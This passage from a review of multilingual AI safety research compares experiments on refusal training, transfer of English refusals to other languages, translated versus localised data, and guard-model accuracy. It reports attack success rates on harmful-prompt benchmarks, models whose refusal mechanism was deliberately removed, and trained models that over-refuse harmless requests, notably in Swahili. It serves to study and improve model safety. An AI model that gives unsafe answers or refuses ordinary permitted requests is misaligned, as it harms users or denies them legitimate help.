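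Aziz and colleagues also tried the method on IndoSafety, which includes harms specific to Indonesia. The classifier missed about 5% of all harmful prompts and only 2% to 3% of those about regional sensitivities. This suggests that a direction computed mostly from translated English prompts can also help detect local harms. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so they used everyday instructions from PolyRefuse. The classifier may have been reacting to any mention of religion or ethnicity, and the test did not measure how often it flags harmless questions about either.

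### How much new data a language needs

If the more optimistic reading is right, a few dozen examples, even machine-translated ones like those Aziz and colleagues used, may be enough to set the boundary in a new language. A developer could probably afford to have a speaker check 64 prompts in each of a hundred languages.

If Oppong and colleagues are right, 64 examples would be far too few, because moving a threshold can't create a distinction the model doesn't make. Such a model would first need much more text in the language, though their measurements don't show how much.

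Balani and Panda's results suggest a need between these extremes. A small set of examples might stop a model from answering blatantly harmful requests but leave it unable to tell a question about killing weeds from a threat. If so, the most useful new data would be matched harmful and harmless prompts, like AfriGuard's, that native speakers have written or at least checked.

Whether a model represents harm in a language probably depends on both the language and the model, even within one resource tier. On the hard prompts, the AUC stayed at nearly 0.8 for Swahili but fell almost to chance for Amharic. Aziz and colleagues recommend testing whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a remedy. A few hundred closely matched prompts, checked by speakers of the language, would make that test much more informative than the easy prompts they used. A high AUC with few refusals would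 suggest that the model needs recalibration, while an AUC near 0.5 would suggest that it needs more text in the language.

Recalibration also requires access to the model's internal states every time the model runs, and companies that use a model only through a paid service usually don't have that access. Training a model on the same 64 examples would change its weights instead, and none of these measurements shows that this would produce the same improvement.

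## Training experiments on whether English refusals carry over

Researchers can test whether a model needs refusal examples in each language by training it on refusals in some languages, then sending it harmful requests in others. If English refusals carry over fully, a model trained only on English examples should be as safe in Slovenian as one trained on Slovenian examples.

A finished model already refuses many requests, which makes it hard to tell what new data has added. So Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two public versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, whose refusal direction other developers had removed. These versions gave unsafe answers to 59.4% and 67.9% of the harmful requests in the test set of RefusEU, the team's synthetic dataset in 12 European languages. The team then trained both models with DPO on different parts of RefusEU.

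This design has a weakness. Removing the direction disables refusals but probably leaves much of what the models learned about harm from Meta's safety training, which was not limited to English. Training on English pairs may therefore partly restore a refusal mechanism that already worked in several languages. A model that had never learned to refuse in Slovenian might gain less from the same training.

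### Four mixtures and two model sizes

The researchers compared four training mixtures. The balanced mixture has the same number of pairs in all 12 languages. The high-resource mixture has only English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text online than Swahili or Amharic. These are the average attack success rates:

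| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 67.17% | 68.69% |
| Balanced | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 0.17% | 0.77% |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 0.59% | 5.18% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 1.17% | 9.06% |
| No English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 1.17% | 2.86% |

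Training on English pairs alone eliminated about 94% of the 8B model's unsafe answers in the lower-resource languages and 87% of the 70B model's.

Including the other languages in training clearly helped the 70B model but not the 8B model. After English-only training, the 70B model gave unsafe answers to 19.80% of requests in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after balanced training. The 8B model did slightly better with English-only training, averaging 2.52% unsafe answers across all 12 languages, compared with 3.52% after balanced training.

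Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest rates on both models, but in their table it had the highest average of the four mixtures on the 8B model. Their conclusion that English-only training is insufficient therefore rests mainly on the 70B results.

The best mixture for the 8B model was the one without English, at 2.13%. It is the balanced mixture without its 2,889 English pairs, and there is no obvious reason those pairs would make a model less safe. The gap between the two mixtures may reflect variation between training runs, since the team reports only one result per mixture. If so, the one-point advantage of English-only training over balanced training means little. The 70B model's eight-point gap in the lower-resource languages is harder to explain this way.

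Even that gap could come from either dataset size or language mix, because the two changed together. The English-only mixture has a twelfth as many pairs as the balanced one. Every run made three passes through its data, so the English-only model also had about a twelfth as much training. On the 70B model, the rate in the lower-resource languages falls every time the dataset grows, so size could explain the order of the four mixtures just as well as language. A fairer comparison would spread 2,889 pairs over the 12 languages, about 240 in each.

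### One language at a time

A second set of runs avoids the problem of size. The team trained the 8B model separately on each language, always with 2,889 pairs, and tested it in all 12. Averaging the published results gives these figures:

| Training language | Unsafe answers in that language | Unsafe answers, average of 12 languages | Answers in the user's language, average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
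| English | 0.9% | 2.5% | 68% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.5% | 50% |
| German | 1.2% | 5.8% | 44% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.1% | 62% |
| Spanish | 0.8% | 8.3% | 63% |
| Czech | 1.2% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Slovenian | 1.6% | 10.8% | 63% |
| Italian | 4.7% | 10.8% | 89% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 11.2% | 65% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 11.5% | 85% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 15.1% | 44% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 20.8% | 60% |

English was the best single language to train on. For seven of the other 11 languages, training on English pairs worked better than training on pairs in the language itself. Latvian requests, for example, got unsafe answers 6.2% of the time after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

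The ranking may be due to Llama having learned most of its language and its original refusals from English, though the experiment doesn't test this. Poor training pairs are an unlikely reason, since French and German came second and third even though many of their rejected replies were not dangerous.

### Refusals in the wrong language

The 8B model became safer, but it also answered in the user's language less often, as the last column of the table shows. Before this training, it answered about nine in ten requests in that language. Most single-language runs lowered that to between 44% and 68%.

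The pattern is clearest in Slovak. After training on Italian, the model answered Slovak requests in Slovak 78.6% of the time, and 25.3% of its answers were unsafe. After training on French, it answered in Slovak only 7.6% of the time, and 1.9% of its answers were unsafe. A refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful information, but the user may not understand the explanation or any offer of help.

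Language switching may also partly explain why the two model sizes had different results. After English-only training, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to 3.63% of Slovak requests but answered only 23.4% of the requests in Slovak. If all the unsafe answers were in Slovak, about 16% of its Slovak answers were unsafe. The 70B model, which almost always answered in Slovak, had a similar unsafe rate of 13.54%. The 8B model may have looked safer because it often switched to another language, presumably English, in which it refused more reliably.

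This can't be the whole explanation. When prompted in Polish, the 8B model answered in Polish 75.9% of the time, and 2.04% of all its answers were unsafe, so at most 2.7% of its Polish answers were unsafe. English refusals evidently produce some safe behaviour in Polish itself. Reporting attack success separately for answers in the user's language and in other languages would show how much.

Balanced training didn't solve the problem for the 8B model either. The model answered French requests in French only 22.3% of the time, even though the balanced mixture contained thousands of French pairs. Training on the high-resource mixture worked best, producing answers in the user's language about 81% of the time on average.

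### Effects on knowledge and writing

None of the mixtures reduced the model's general knowledge much. No score on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by more than about three quarters of a point from the model's starting level. The team ran the exam in nine of the training languages plus Chinese and Korean.

A multiple-choice exam doesn't require a model to write, however. The researchers also gave the models 50 everyday tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had gpt-oss-120b score the answers from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, balanced training lowered the 70B model's correctness score from 4.15 to 3.31 and the 8B model's from 2.05 to 1.71. Parts of the published fluency and correctness tables are identical, which suggests copying errors, so these scores are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that training on only refusals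 can make a model less useful without changing its exam results. Mixing in helpful answers to harmless requests might prevent that.

On two other prompt sets, which test for toxic language, all four versions of the 8B model had average rates below 4%. English-only training had a lower average rate than balanced training on one set (0.99% against 2.23%) and tied with it on the other. The 8B model's good results after English-only training are therefore not limited to RefusEU's own test.

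### Teaching a model from its own English answers

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use a model's behaviour in English to train its behaviour in other languages. Two copies of the same model act as teacher and student. For the imaginary ban on discussing driving documents, the student would receive only a Bengali question about renewing a license. The teacher would also receive the English version and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. The teacher stays fixed while training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

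Nobody has to supply a refusal, because one copy of the model writes the reply during training. In one variant the student writes it and the teacher's probabilities serve as corrections. In the other the teacher writes it. The quantity that training lowers is

loss = average over tokens of wₜ · KL(student ‖ teacher),

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The weight wₜ is the teacher's certainty multiplied by one minus the student's probability for the teacher's preferred token, rescaled so that the weights average 1. Suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9. If the student gives the preferred token a probability of 0.1, the weight before rescaling is 0.81, and if the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the words at which the student would depart from a confident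 refusal.

The training requests came from XSafety, a professionally translated set of 2,800 prompts, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Qin and colleagues then tested ten languages with MultiJail. They counted invalid replies as failures along with unsafe ones, so these rates are higher than a count of unsafe answers alone would be. The figures are for the variant in which the student writes the replies:

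| Language | In training? | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Thai | No | 10.8% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |

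Llama improved greatly in Swahili and Javanese, although this training included neither language. Qwen barely improved in Javanese, and its Swahili rate stayed very high because 61% of its Swahili replies were invalid, while only 6.7% were unsafe. In one published case, Qwen's response before this training treated a harmful Swahili request as a question about a wedding. After training, its English reasoning identified the harm, but its Swahili reply was still muddled.

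Llama's average failure rate across the ten languages was lowest when the teacher received both the English request and the instruction to reason in English. It was 2.0% with both, 7.0% with only the request, and 8.0% with only the instruction. The strong language used for this does not have to be English, since Chinese worked nearly as well for Qwen.

The method also did better than SFT or DPO on replies written by GPT-4o, although the comparison with SFT probably overstates its advantage. SFT cut Llama's score on a multilingual knowledge exam from 48.2 to 17.7, which is worse than guessing among four options, so the SFT was probably too aggressive. Self-distillation left the score almost unchanged.

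This approach doesn't need refusals in the target language, but it still needs some text in that language. The main runs always included translated requests in Arabic and Bengali, so they don't show that English requests alone would have been enough to help Swahili. Qin and colleagues also note that bad translations can harm training, and that the model must already refuse well in the strong language.

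### Training only the parts involved in refusals

Miao and colleagues found that models use some of the same internal links to refuse in English and in other languages. They then translated English requests and refusals into other languages, ran SFT on all of them, and updated only the weights associated with the English refusal links, which were less than 1% of each model's weights.

Updating a targeted selection of weights lowered the average rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail across 12 languages from 31.9% to 5.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.9% to 2.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Much of the gain on Llama came from the training data rather than the choice of weights, since updating an equally large random selection lowered the rate to 9.0%. For Gemma, LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights, also reached 2.5%. The choice of weights mattered most for Qwen3-8B, where the targeted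 method reached 8.3% and every alternative stayed above 24%.

The researchers explain the transfer with an approximation. For a small training step of size η, the loss on Swahili refusals changes by about

−η · (g_en · g_sw + α · |g_sw|²),

where g_en and g_sw are the gradients for English and Swahili, meaning the lists of how strongly each shared weight affects the loss in each language, and α is the emphasis on Swahili examples. The first term is the contribution of the English data. It lowers the Swahili loss only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. The second is the contribution of the Swahili data, which can't be negative.

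Suppose a model has two weights, g_en is (1, 0), g_sw is (0.2, 1) and α is 1. The English term is 0.2 and the Swahili term is 1.04, so the English example helps Swahili about a fifth as much as the Swahili example does. If the English term were −0.2, English training would make Swahili refusals slightly less likely. Miao and colleagues compared how the shared units respond to harmful and harmless prompts in each language, but didn't measure these gradients directly. They found that the responses were similar to English in every language, but generally less so in languages with less training text.

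They also tested whether the translated examples were necessary, by training with English examples alone:

| Model | Training examples | AdvBench, unsafe | MultiJail, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | English only | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | English and translations | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | English only | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | English and translations | 1.8% | 8.3% |

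Training on English alone produced most of the improvement in Gemma, but Qwen needed the translations. The paper gives two different MultiJail rates for the untrained Qwen, 15.2% and 28.1%, so it is unclear whether English-only training made it more or less safe there. English-only training did help Qwen on AdvBench, whichever baseline is right.

Adding refusals did not make the models much more reluctant to answer harmless questions. On XSTest, over-refusal fell slightly for Gemma and Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen.

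### Related languages, distant languages and model size

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that refusals transfer better between related languages, but their single-language runs support this only for some pairs. After training on Spanish, the 8B model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of Portuguese requests, compared with 4.9% after training on Portuguese itself. Czech and Polish also helped each other. But Latvian, the closest relative of Lithuanian in the dataset, was one of the worst languages to train on for Lithuanian, with 18.0% unsafe answers compared with 8.6% after training on Italian. Training on Italian helped little with Spanish, a related language (12.4%), while training on Polish helped much more (4.7%).

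The team's main evidence is that related languages had similar rates after the same training. The rates could be similar because the model handles both languages about equally well, even if neither helps the other. A developer adding Slovak would have done better to train on English pairs (3.6%) or French pairs (1.9%) than on Czech pairs (6.1%), though these rates don't account for how often the model then replied in Slovak.

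There is good evidence that refusals can carry over to distant languages when the training data covers several others. The Swahili and Javanese results for Llama support this. Miao and colleagues also trained Gemma five times, each time leaving out a different language and then testing the model in that language. On MultiJail, unsafe answers in the left-out language fell from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean, from 13.7% to 2.9% for Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. Neuwinger and colleagues report that languages outside their training set improved almost as much as those in it. Transfer from English alone is less certain, as the contrast between Gemma and Qwen shows.

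These tests mostly use harms that English data already covers. RefusEU trains and tests on the same 14 categories, and MultiJail and AdvBench are translations from English. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether English refusals protect people from local harms.

The effect of model size is the least settled question. The training results for self-distillation and shared links come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the comparison across sizes depends on two Llama models. The larger one kept to the user's language, and adding languages to its training greatly reduced its unsafe answers. The smaller one often switched languages, which makes its low rates of unsafe answers hard to interpret. Repeating the experiment several times with datasets of equal size would show whether larger models depend more on refusals in each language.

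## Training experiments with translated, localised and native data

A developer who wants to train a model on Swahili refusals can have speakers write them, machine-translate English examples, or have a language model add Kenyan details to a translation. The experiments relevant to this choice each vary a slightly different factor, such as the kind of harm, the quality of the translation or the stage of training.

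### Global harms, local harms or both

In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues trained a model on multilingual safety data and measured global and local harms separately. They took 100 natively written prompts per language from the Aya red-teaming dataset, half global and half local, and used Cohere's Command R+ to generate many rephrased versions. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This gave 5,457 safety examples in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. The team trained an early version of Aya 23 8B, Cohere's multilingual model, on a mix of these and 30,000 general examples.

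On English prompts translated into the other languages, SFT on the preferred answers cut the share of harmful replies by 56.6%. Adding DPO after SFT gave a similar reduction, 54.7%, and made the model more useful. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's on 71% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.4% after SFT alone. DPO without SFT was worse for both safety and usefulness.

The team then trained separate models on only the global or only the local examples. These are the shares of harmful replies to the natively written prompts:

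| Training and test | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, local test prompts | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| SFT, global test prompts | 12.7% | 11.0% | 12.6% |
| SFT and DPO, local test prompts | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| SFT and DPO, global test prompts | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

The published reductions imply that the original model gave harmful replies to about 26% of the local prompts and 36% of the global ones. Training on local examples therefore greatly reduced global harms, and vice versa. After DPO, local examples reduced global harms more than global examples did.

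That last result is less certain than it looks. The model trained on both global and local examples had also seen local ones, and there is no obvious reason why adding global examples would raise the rate on global prompts from 8.0% to 12.9%. Each figure seems to come from a single trained model, so some of the gap may be chance. After SFT alone, the three mixtures were within two percentage points of each other.

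All the training prompts were derived from natively written ones, so the experiment compares kinds of harm and provides little evidence about where training data should come from. Still, after SFT and DPO, harmful replies fell less on translated prompts (55%) than on natively written local (about 60%) or global (64%) prompts, possibly because the model improved more on prompts that resembled its training data. If so, a model trained on translations might score best on translated tests, which would be a reason to test with natively written prompts whatever the training data.

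Native examples did not always help either. Harmful replies fell by 79.0% in Arabic but only 32.1% in French, where the rate for local harms rose even though the training data included examples of them.

### Gains and costs of training on MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues used far more data, most of it built from translated templates. In their SFT mixture, refusals made up 10.5% of the training signal, helpful answers to harmless requests made up 16%, and general instructions made up the rest. For DPO, they sampled several answers to each prompt from the SFT-trained model and paired a good answer with a bad one. With Apertus-8B, this produced 58,272 pairs, of which 53,184 trained the model to answer harmless requests. Few pairs concerned harmful requests because the SFT-trained model rarely complied with them.

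The table shows four models before and after both rounds of training. The first two measures are averaged across the languages in the HarmBench collection, and the third is the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
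| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

Both Apertus models gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo became much safer but refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Its over-refusal rate stayed at about 10% in English, so the increase came entirely from other languages. In Swahili, Olmo's unsafe answers fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, while its over-refusal rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, because human raters disputed about a third of the harmless labels, but many Swahili speakers would probably find the trained model less useful than the original.

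All four models' mathematics scores fell, Llama's by 15.5 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused the drop, and their other runs partly support this. When they trained versions not yet trained as assistants on the safety data alone, the mathematics score rose by about five points for Olmo and four for Qwen3.5, barely changed for Llama, and fell by about five points for Apertus-8B. A developer might therefore avoid much of the loss by using better general data, though these runs began from lower scores than the finished models had.

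### Languages absent from the training data

MSafeTemp's HarmBench test includes 16 languages that are not in its training data. In those languages, Apertus-8B's rate of unsafe answers to translated requests fell from 11.0% to 2.3% after training. In the 43 non-English languages it was trained on, the rate fell from 10.2% to 1.1%. For Llama, the final rates in the two groups were almost the same, at 2.1% and 2.0%.

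Many of the 16 have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian, Galician to Portuguese, and Luxembourgish to German. The African languages are a harder test:

| Language | In training? | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 20.3% → 1.0% | 16.8% → 2.6% |
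| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 15.7% → 2.6% | 20.4% → 2.4% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

Including a language in training made a large difference for Apertus. Its rates in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba fell below 1.5%, while its rates in Hausa and Zulu improved much less. The pattern was similar but weaker for Llama. Averaging over all 16 languages hides this difference, and training in 44 other languages may not be enough to make a model safe in Hausa.

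Olmo gave unsafe answers in Amharic more often after training that included Amharic. This increase may be based on very few answers, since the judge could score fewer than 30 in at least one language in Olmo's results. If the increase is real, the original rate may have been low because Olmo's Amharic was poor.

### Whether the localised examples helped

The appendices to the MSafeTemp paper do not describe any run that separates localised training data from translated data. The SFT mixture contains 39,168 localised harmful requests, about 1.8% of the training signal, and many more generic ones. Some runs omit the general instruction data, but none omits the localised requests.

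After training, the models almost never answered localised requests unsafely. Apertus-8B answered 0.1% of them unsafely, compared with 1.2% of translated requests. Its rate for localised requests was also 0.1% in the languages absent from training, down from 13.7% before training. Apertus had therefore learned to refuse requests naming, for example, Welsh or Nepali groups and institutions without seeing any examples in Welsh or Nepali. Localised examples in other languages may have helped, or the generic refusals may have been enough.

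A model could also lower its rate by learning to treat the mere name of a local minority or a massacre as a reason to refuse. The team lists localised requests only among those the model should refuse, with no harmless requests built from the same cultural cards. The over-refusal test would probably miss this problem because its harmless prompts don't draw on the cards either. Testing the model on ordinary questions about the same groups and events would show whether this happened.

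A comparison with RefusEU, the European dataset whose requests a model generated directly in each language, also leaves the question open. Neuwinger and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail, one trained on RefusEU and one on MSafeTemp. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the RefusEU version gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of requests and the MSafeTemp version to 1.7%, even though RefusEU contains none of these languages and MSafeTemp contains two. But the datasets differ in far more than the origin of their prompts. The RefusEU version might also be refusing too much, which MultiJail can't detect because it has no harmless requests.

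### The source of the warning about translated data

In their August 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues report that "naively translated training data reduces performance", citing *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025). Tan, Chua and colleagues built a guard model, which the Singapore government uses to classify harmful text and which does not produce refusals.

The classifier uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, and a small trained network to label the text as safe or unsafe from those numbers. Tan and colleagues trained the network mostly on Singlish comments from Singaporean web forums. To cover Malay and Tamil as well, they had GPT-4o-mini translate the comments, and then tested whether the translations helped.

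They measured performance with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A classifier with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40% has an F1 of about 53%. These are the F1 scores on the Tamil parts of three Singaporean test sets:

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
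|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish and some English (final version) | 66.5% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Singlish only | 50.9% | 45.6% | 30.0% |
| Singlish, plus Malay and Tamil translations | 23.1% | 36.5% | 23.1% |
| Tamil translations only | 21.2% | 21.3% | 9.2% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they differ in whether the data includes translations. Adding translations lowered the score on all three tests. A classifier trained without any Tamil did better on Tamil than one trained on machine-translated Tamil.

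Tan and colleagues read some of the translations and suspect that GPT-4o-mini either softened the abuse or misunderstood the context. That would explain the damage, because if a hateful comment becomes mild in Tamil but keeps the label "hateful", the classifier learns to label mild Tamil comments as hateful.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the review's wording suggests. The published figures are for Tamil, which every embedding model the team tried handled poorly, and there was no natively written Tamil for comparison. The translated comments were already local, because Singaporeans had written them about Singaporean matters. The result is therefore evidence against bad translation, but it doesn't show that localised content is better than generic content.

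The team also compared local and public training data. On mostly Singaporean tests, the same classifier reached an average F1 of 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English datasets, and 81.5% when trained on both. The team rejected several other public datasets because they lowered the score. One was the Aya red-teaming dataset, which suggests that natively written data may be of little use outside the country it was written for.

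Bad translations could damage a chatbot in a different way. If a translator softens a harmful request and the dataset still pairs it with a refusal, the model learns to refuse a mild request. That should increase over-refusal more than unsafe answers, though Tan and colleagues' experiment can't test this. Translated refusals have clearly helped some chatbots, including Qwen3-8B in Miao and colleagues' experiment.

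Two other studies that Lemofouet and colleagues summarise suggest that quality matters more than whether a text is a translation. In one on Hindi, training on 40,000 filtered translations worked as well as or better than training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. In the other, the CultureGuard guard model performed better in languages other than English than models trained on translated English data. CultureGuard's training text also went through Google Translate after a model had adapted it, so this result favours localised translations over plain ones but provides no evidence about native writing.

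### English refusals in pretraining

The source of the data may matter less than when it is added to training. For SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Maini and colleagues turned harmful web pages into dialogues with refusals and added them to the pretraining data. They varied the dialogues by replacing the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.

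The dialogues are almost certainly all in English. Their source, FineWeb, is in English, and one of the two systems that scored its pages for harm uses an English embedding model. The safety tests, which include HarmBench and AdvBench, are in English too. The experiment therefore can't show whether refusals learned in pretraining carry over to other languages any better than those learned later.

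Maini and colleagues did measure what the refusals added in English. They changed the pretraining text in steps, and after each step trained the model to be an assistant, fine-tuned it on mathematics problems and counted unsafe answers:

| Pretraining text | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of moderately harmful pages | 33.6% |
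| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points. Removing harmful pages without adding anything raised the rate, perhaps because the model had not been trained on such material and had not learned how to respond to it. Strictly filtering Hausa web text could cause the same problem, although this study did not test Hausa.

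The mathematics step matters because it imitates adapting a finished model. After ordinary safety training, all versions gave almost no unsafe answers. Fine-tuning on mathematics then nearly quadrupled the rate of unsafe answers for the model with standard pretraining but raised it only slightly for the safety-pretrained one. Adding a language is also fine-tuning on harmless data, so training on refusals early might protect a model then too. But learning Yoruba changes a model differently from learning to solve word problems, and the protection might not extend to requests in Yoruba.

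### Starting from a base model

Neuwinger and colleagues applied the same SFT and DPO to Apertus models at three stages: the *base model* (pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant), the model after the developer's own SFT, and the finished assistant.

| Starting point | Apertus-8B, unsafe | Apertus-8B, over-refusal | Apertus-v1.5-8B, unsafe | Apertus-v1.5-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
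| Base model | 1.5% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 9.9% |
| After the developer's SFT | 1.3% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Finished assistant | 1.4% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 6.0% |

For Apertus-8B and Apertus-v1.5, the rate of unsafe answers was almost the same whether safety training started from the base model or came after the rest of the assistant training. Starting from the base model led to somewhat more over-refusal and to lower mathematics scores, by 4.5 points for Apertus-8B and 11 for Apertus-v1.5.

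None of these runs amounts to pretraining on refusals. A base model has already learned its languages and most of its facts from web text before it sees a refusal, whereas SafeLM learned language from text that included refusals. Maini and colleagues also claim that refusals learned early are more durable, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on harmless data afterwards to check whether they still refused.

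Before any of this training, the Apertus-v1.5 base model gave unsafe answers to only 2.3% of harmful requests and refused about a third of harmless ones outside English. These figures are rough because the judge could not score many of the replies, but they suggest that the model's earlier training had included something that resembled refusals. If both base and finished models were already trained on such data, comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

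### The Penn State argument for acting earlier

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for building multilingual safety into pretraining. It is a position paper based on a review of 207 studies. Lucas and several co-authors work at Penn State or other American research institutions.

Lucas and colleagues start from a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, in which the base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource and low-resource languages, 77.4% and 80.4%. After Meta's safety training, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the gap between languages appeared during post-training. Lucas and colleagues trace it to *reward models*, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning to teach it which ones to prefer. In low-resource languages, reward models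 picked the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Reinforcement learning can't teach much with such unreliable scores, and Lucas and colleagues conclude that the remedy must come in pretraining.

The evidence about reward models is a good reason to distrust reinforcement learning in these languages, but a weaker reason to give up on post-training, because SFT doesn't use a reward model. Neuwinger and colleagues reduced Apertus-8B's unsafe answers by 90% in Swahili and 96% in Yoruba with SFT and DPO alone.

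The argument also combines two proposals: collecting more text in low-resource languages and adding refusals to pretraining. If reward models fail because they were trained on too little Hausa, they need more Hausa text of every kind, but that doesn't imply that developers should add refusals to pretraining. Lucas and colleagues argue that small, purpose-built safety collections would be enough and that low-resource languages would not need a proportional share of pretraining text. This would make the plan affordable, but it would leave most of the shortage of ordinary text that they blame for the problem.

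As evidence that early intervention works, they cite *safety context distillation*, which they describe as a pretraining method that reduces harm by 78% to 89%. They credit the figure to a 2024 paper by Üstün and colleagues, whose title describes the Aya model as "instruction finetuned". Aakanksha and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, describe the method as using synthetic data to pass on the refusals of a stronger model, and report that human experts judged the reduction. The title and this description both suggest fine-tuning after pretraining. If that is right, those arguing for pretraining took their main figure from the kind of method they consider inadequate.

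Their comparison with other methods also appears to mix units. A table in the paper gives harm reductions in percentage points and lists 85 for safety distillation in high-resource languages, but Llama 2's harm rate started at about 80%, so it could not have fallen by 85 points. The distillation figures are evidently percentages of the original rate, while those for the other methods are points. On the percentage measure, Meta's safety training reduced harmful answers by a little over half in high-resource languages and a little over a quarter in low-resource ones. Distillation still looks better, but the figures come from different models and tests.

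Lucas and colleagues also ran their own experiment on English dialects. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of the 20 guard models they tested, was right about harmful content 82.8% of the time in Standard American English and 67.1% on average across 50 other dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data shrank the overall gap to at most 0.2 points. Missed harms remained about six points more common in six dialects, including Jamaican and Nigerian English, which they take as a sign that later training can't make up for what pretraining left out. But fine-tuning removed nearly all of the overall gap, which seems to support post-training at least as strongly.

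### Comparisons that nobody has made in these papers

None of these papers trains the same chatbot on equal amounts of translated, localised and natively written refusals. A team could run this comparison in one language with perhaps a thousand harmful requests of each kind, covering the same harms in the same style, and as many harmless ones. It would need to train several copies of the model on each set, because single runs can differ by a few points, and test them all on requests by writers who had not contributed to the training data. Local harms would need a separate score, since translated data might do as well as the other kinds on fraud but much worse on slurs.

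The papers also don't test pretraining on refusals in several languages. SafeLM is small enough to make this practical. One version could be pretrained with its refusals all in English and another with some of them replaced by Swahili ones, with the same amount of ordinary Swahili text in both. Fine-tuning both versions on harmless Hausa text would show whether a model still refuses after learning a new language, and whether including non-English refusals in pretraining helps.

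## How far automatic judges and filters can be trusted

Guard models decide which synthetic examples go into a dataset, so their errors change what a model learns. When researchers test a model, judge models grade its answers, and grading errors change how safe it appears. In some studies, the same models do both jobs.

### Requests that a filter removes

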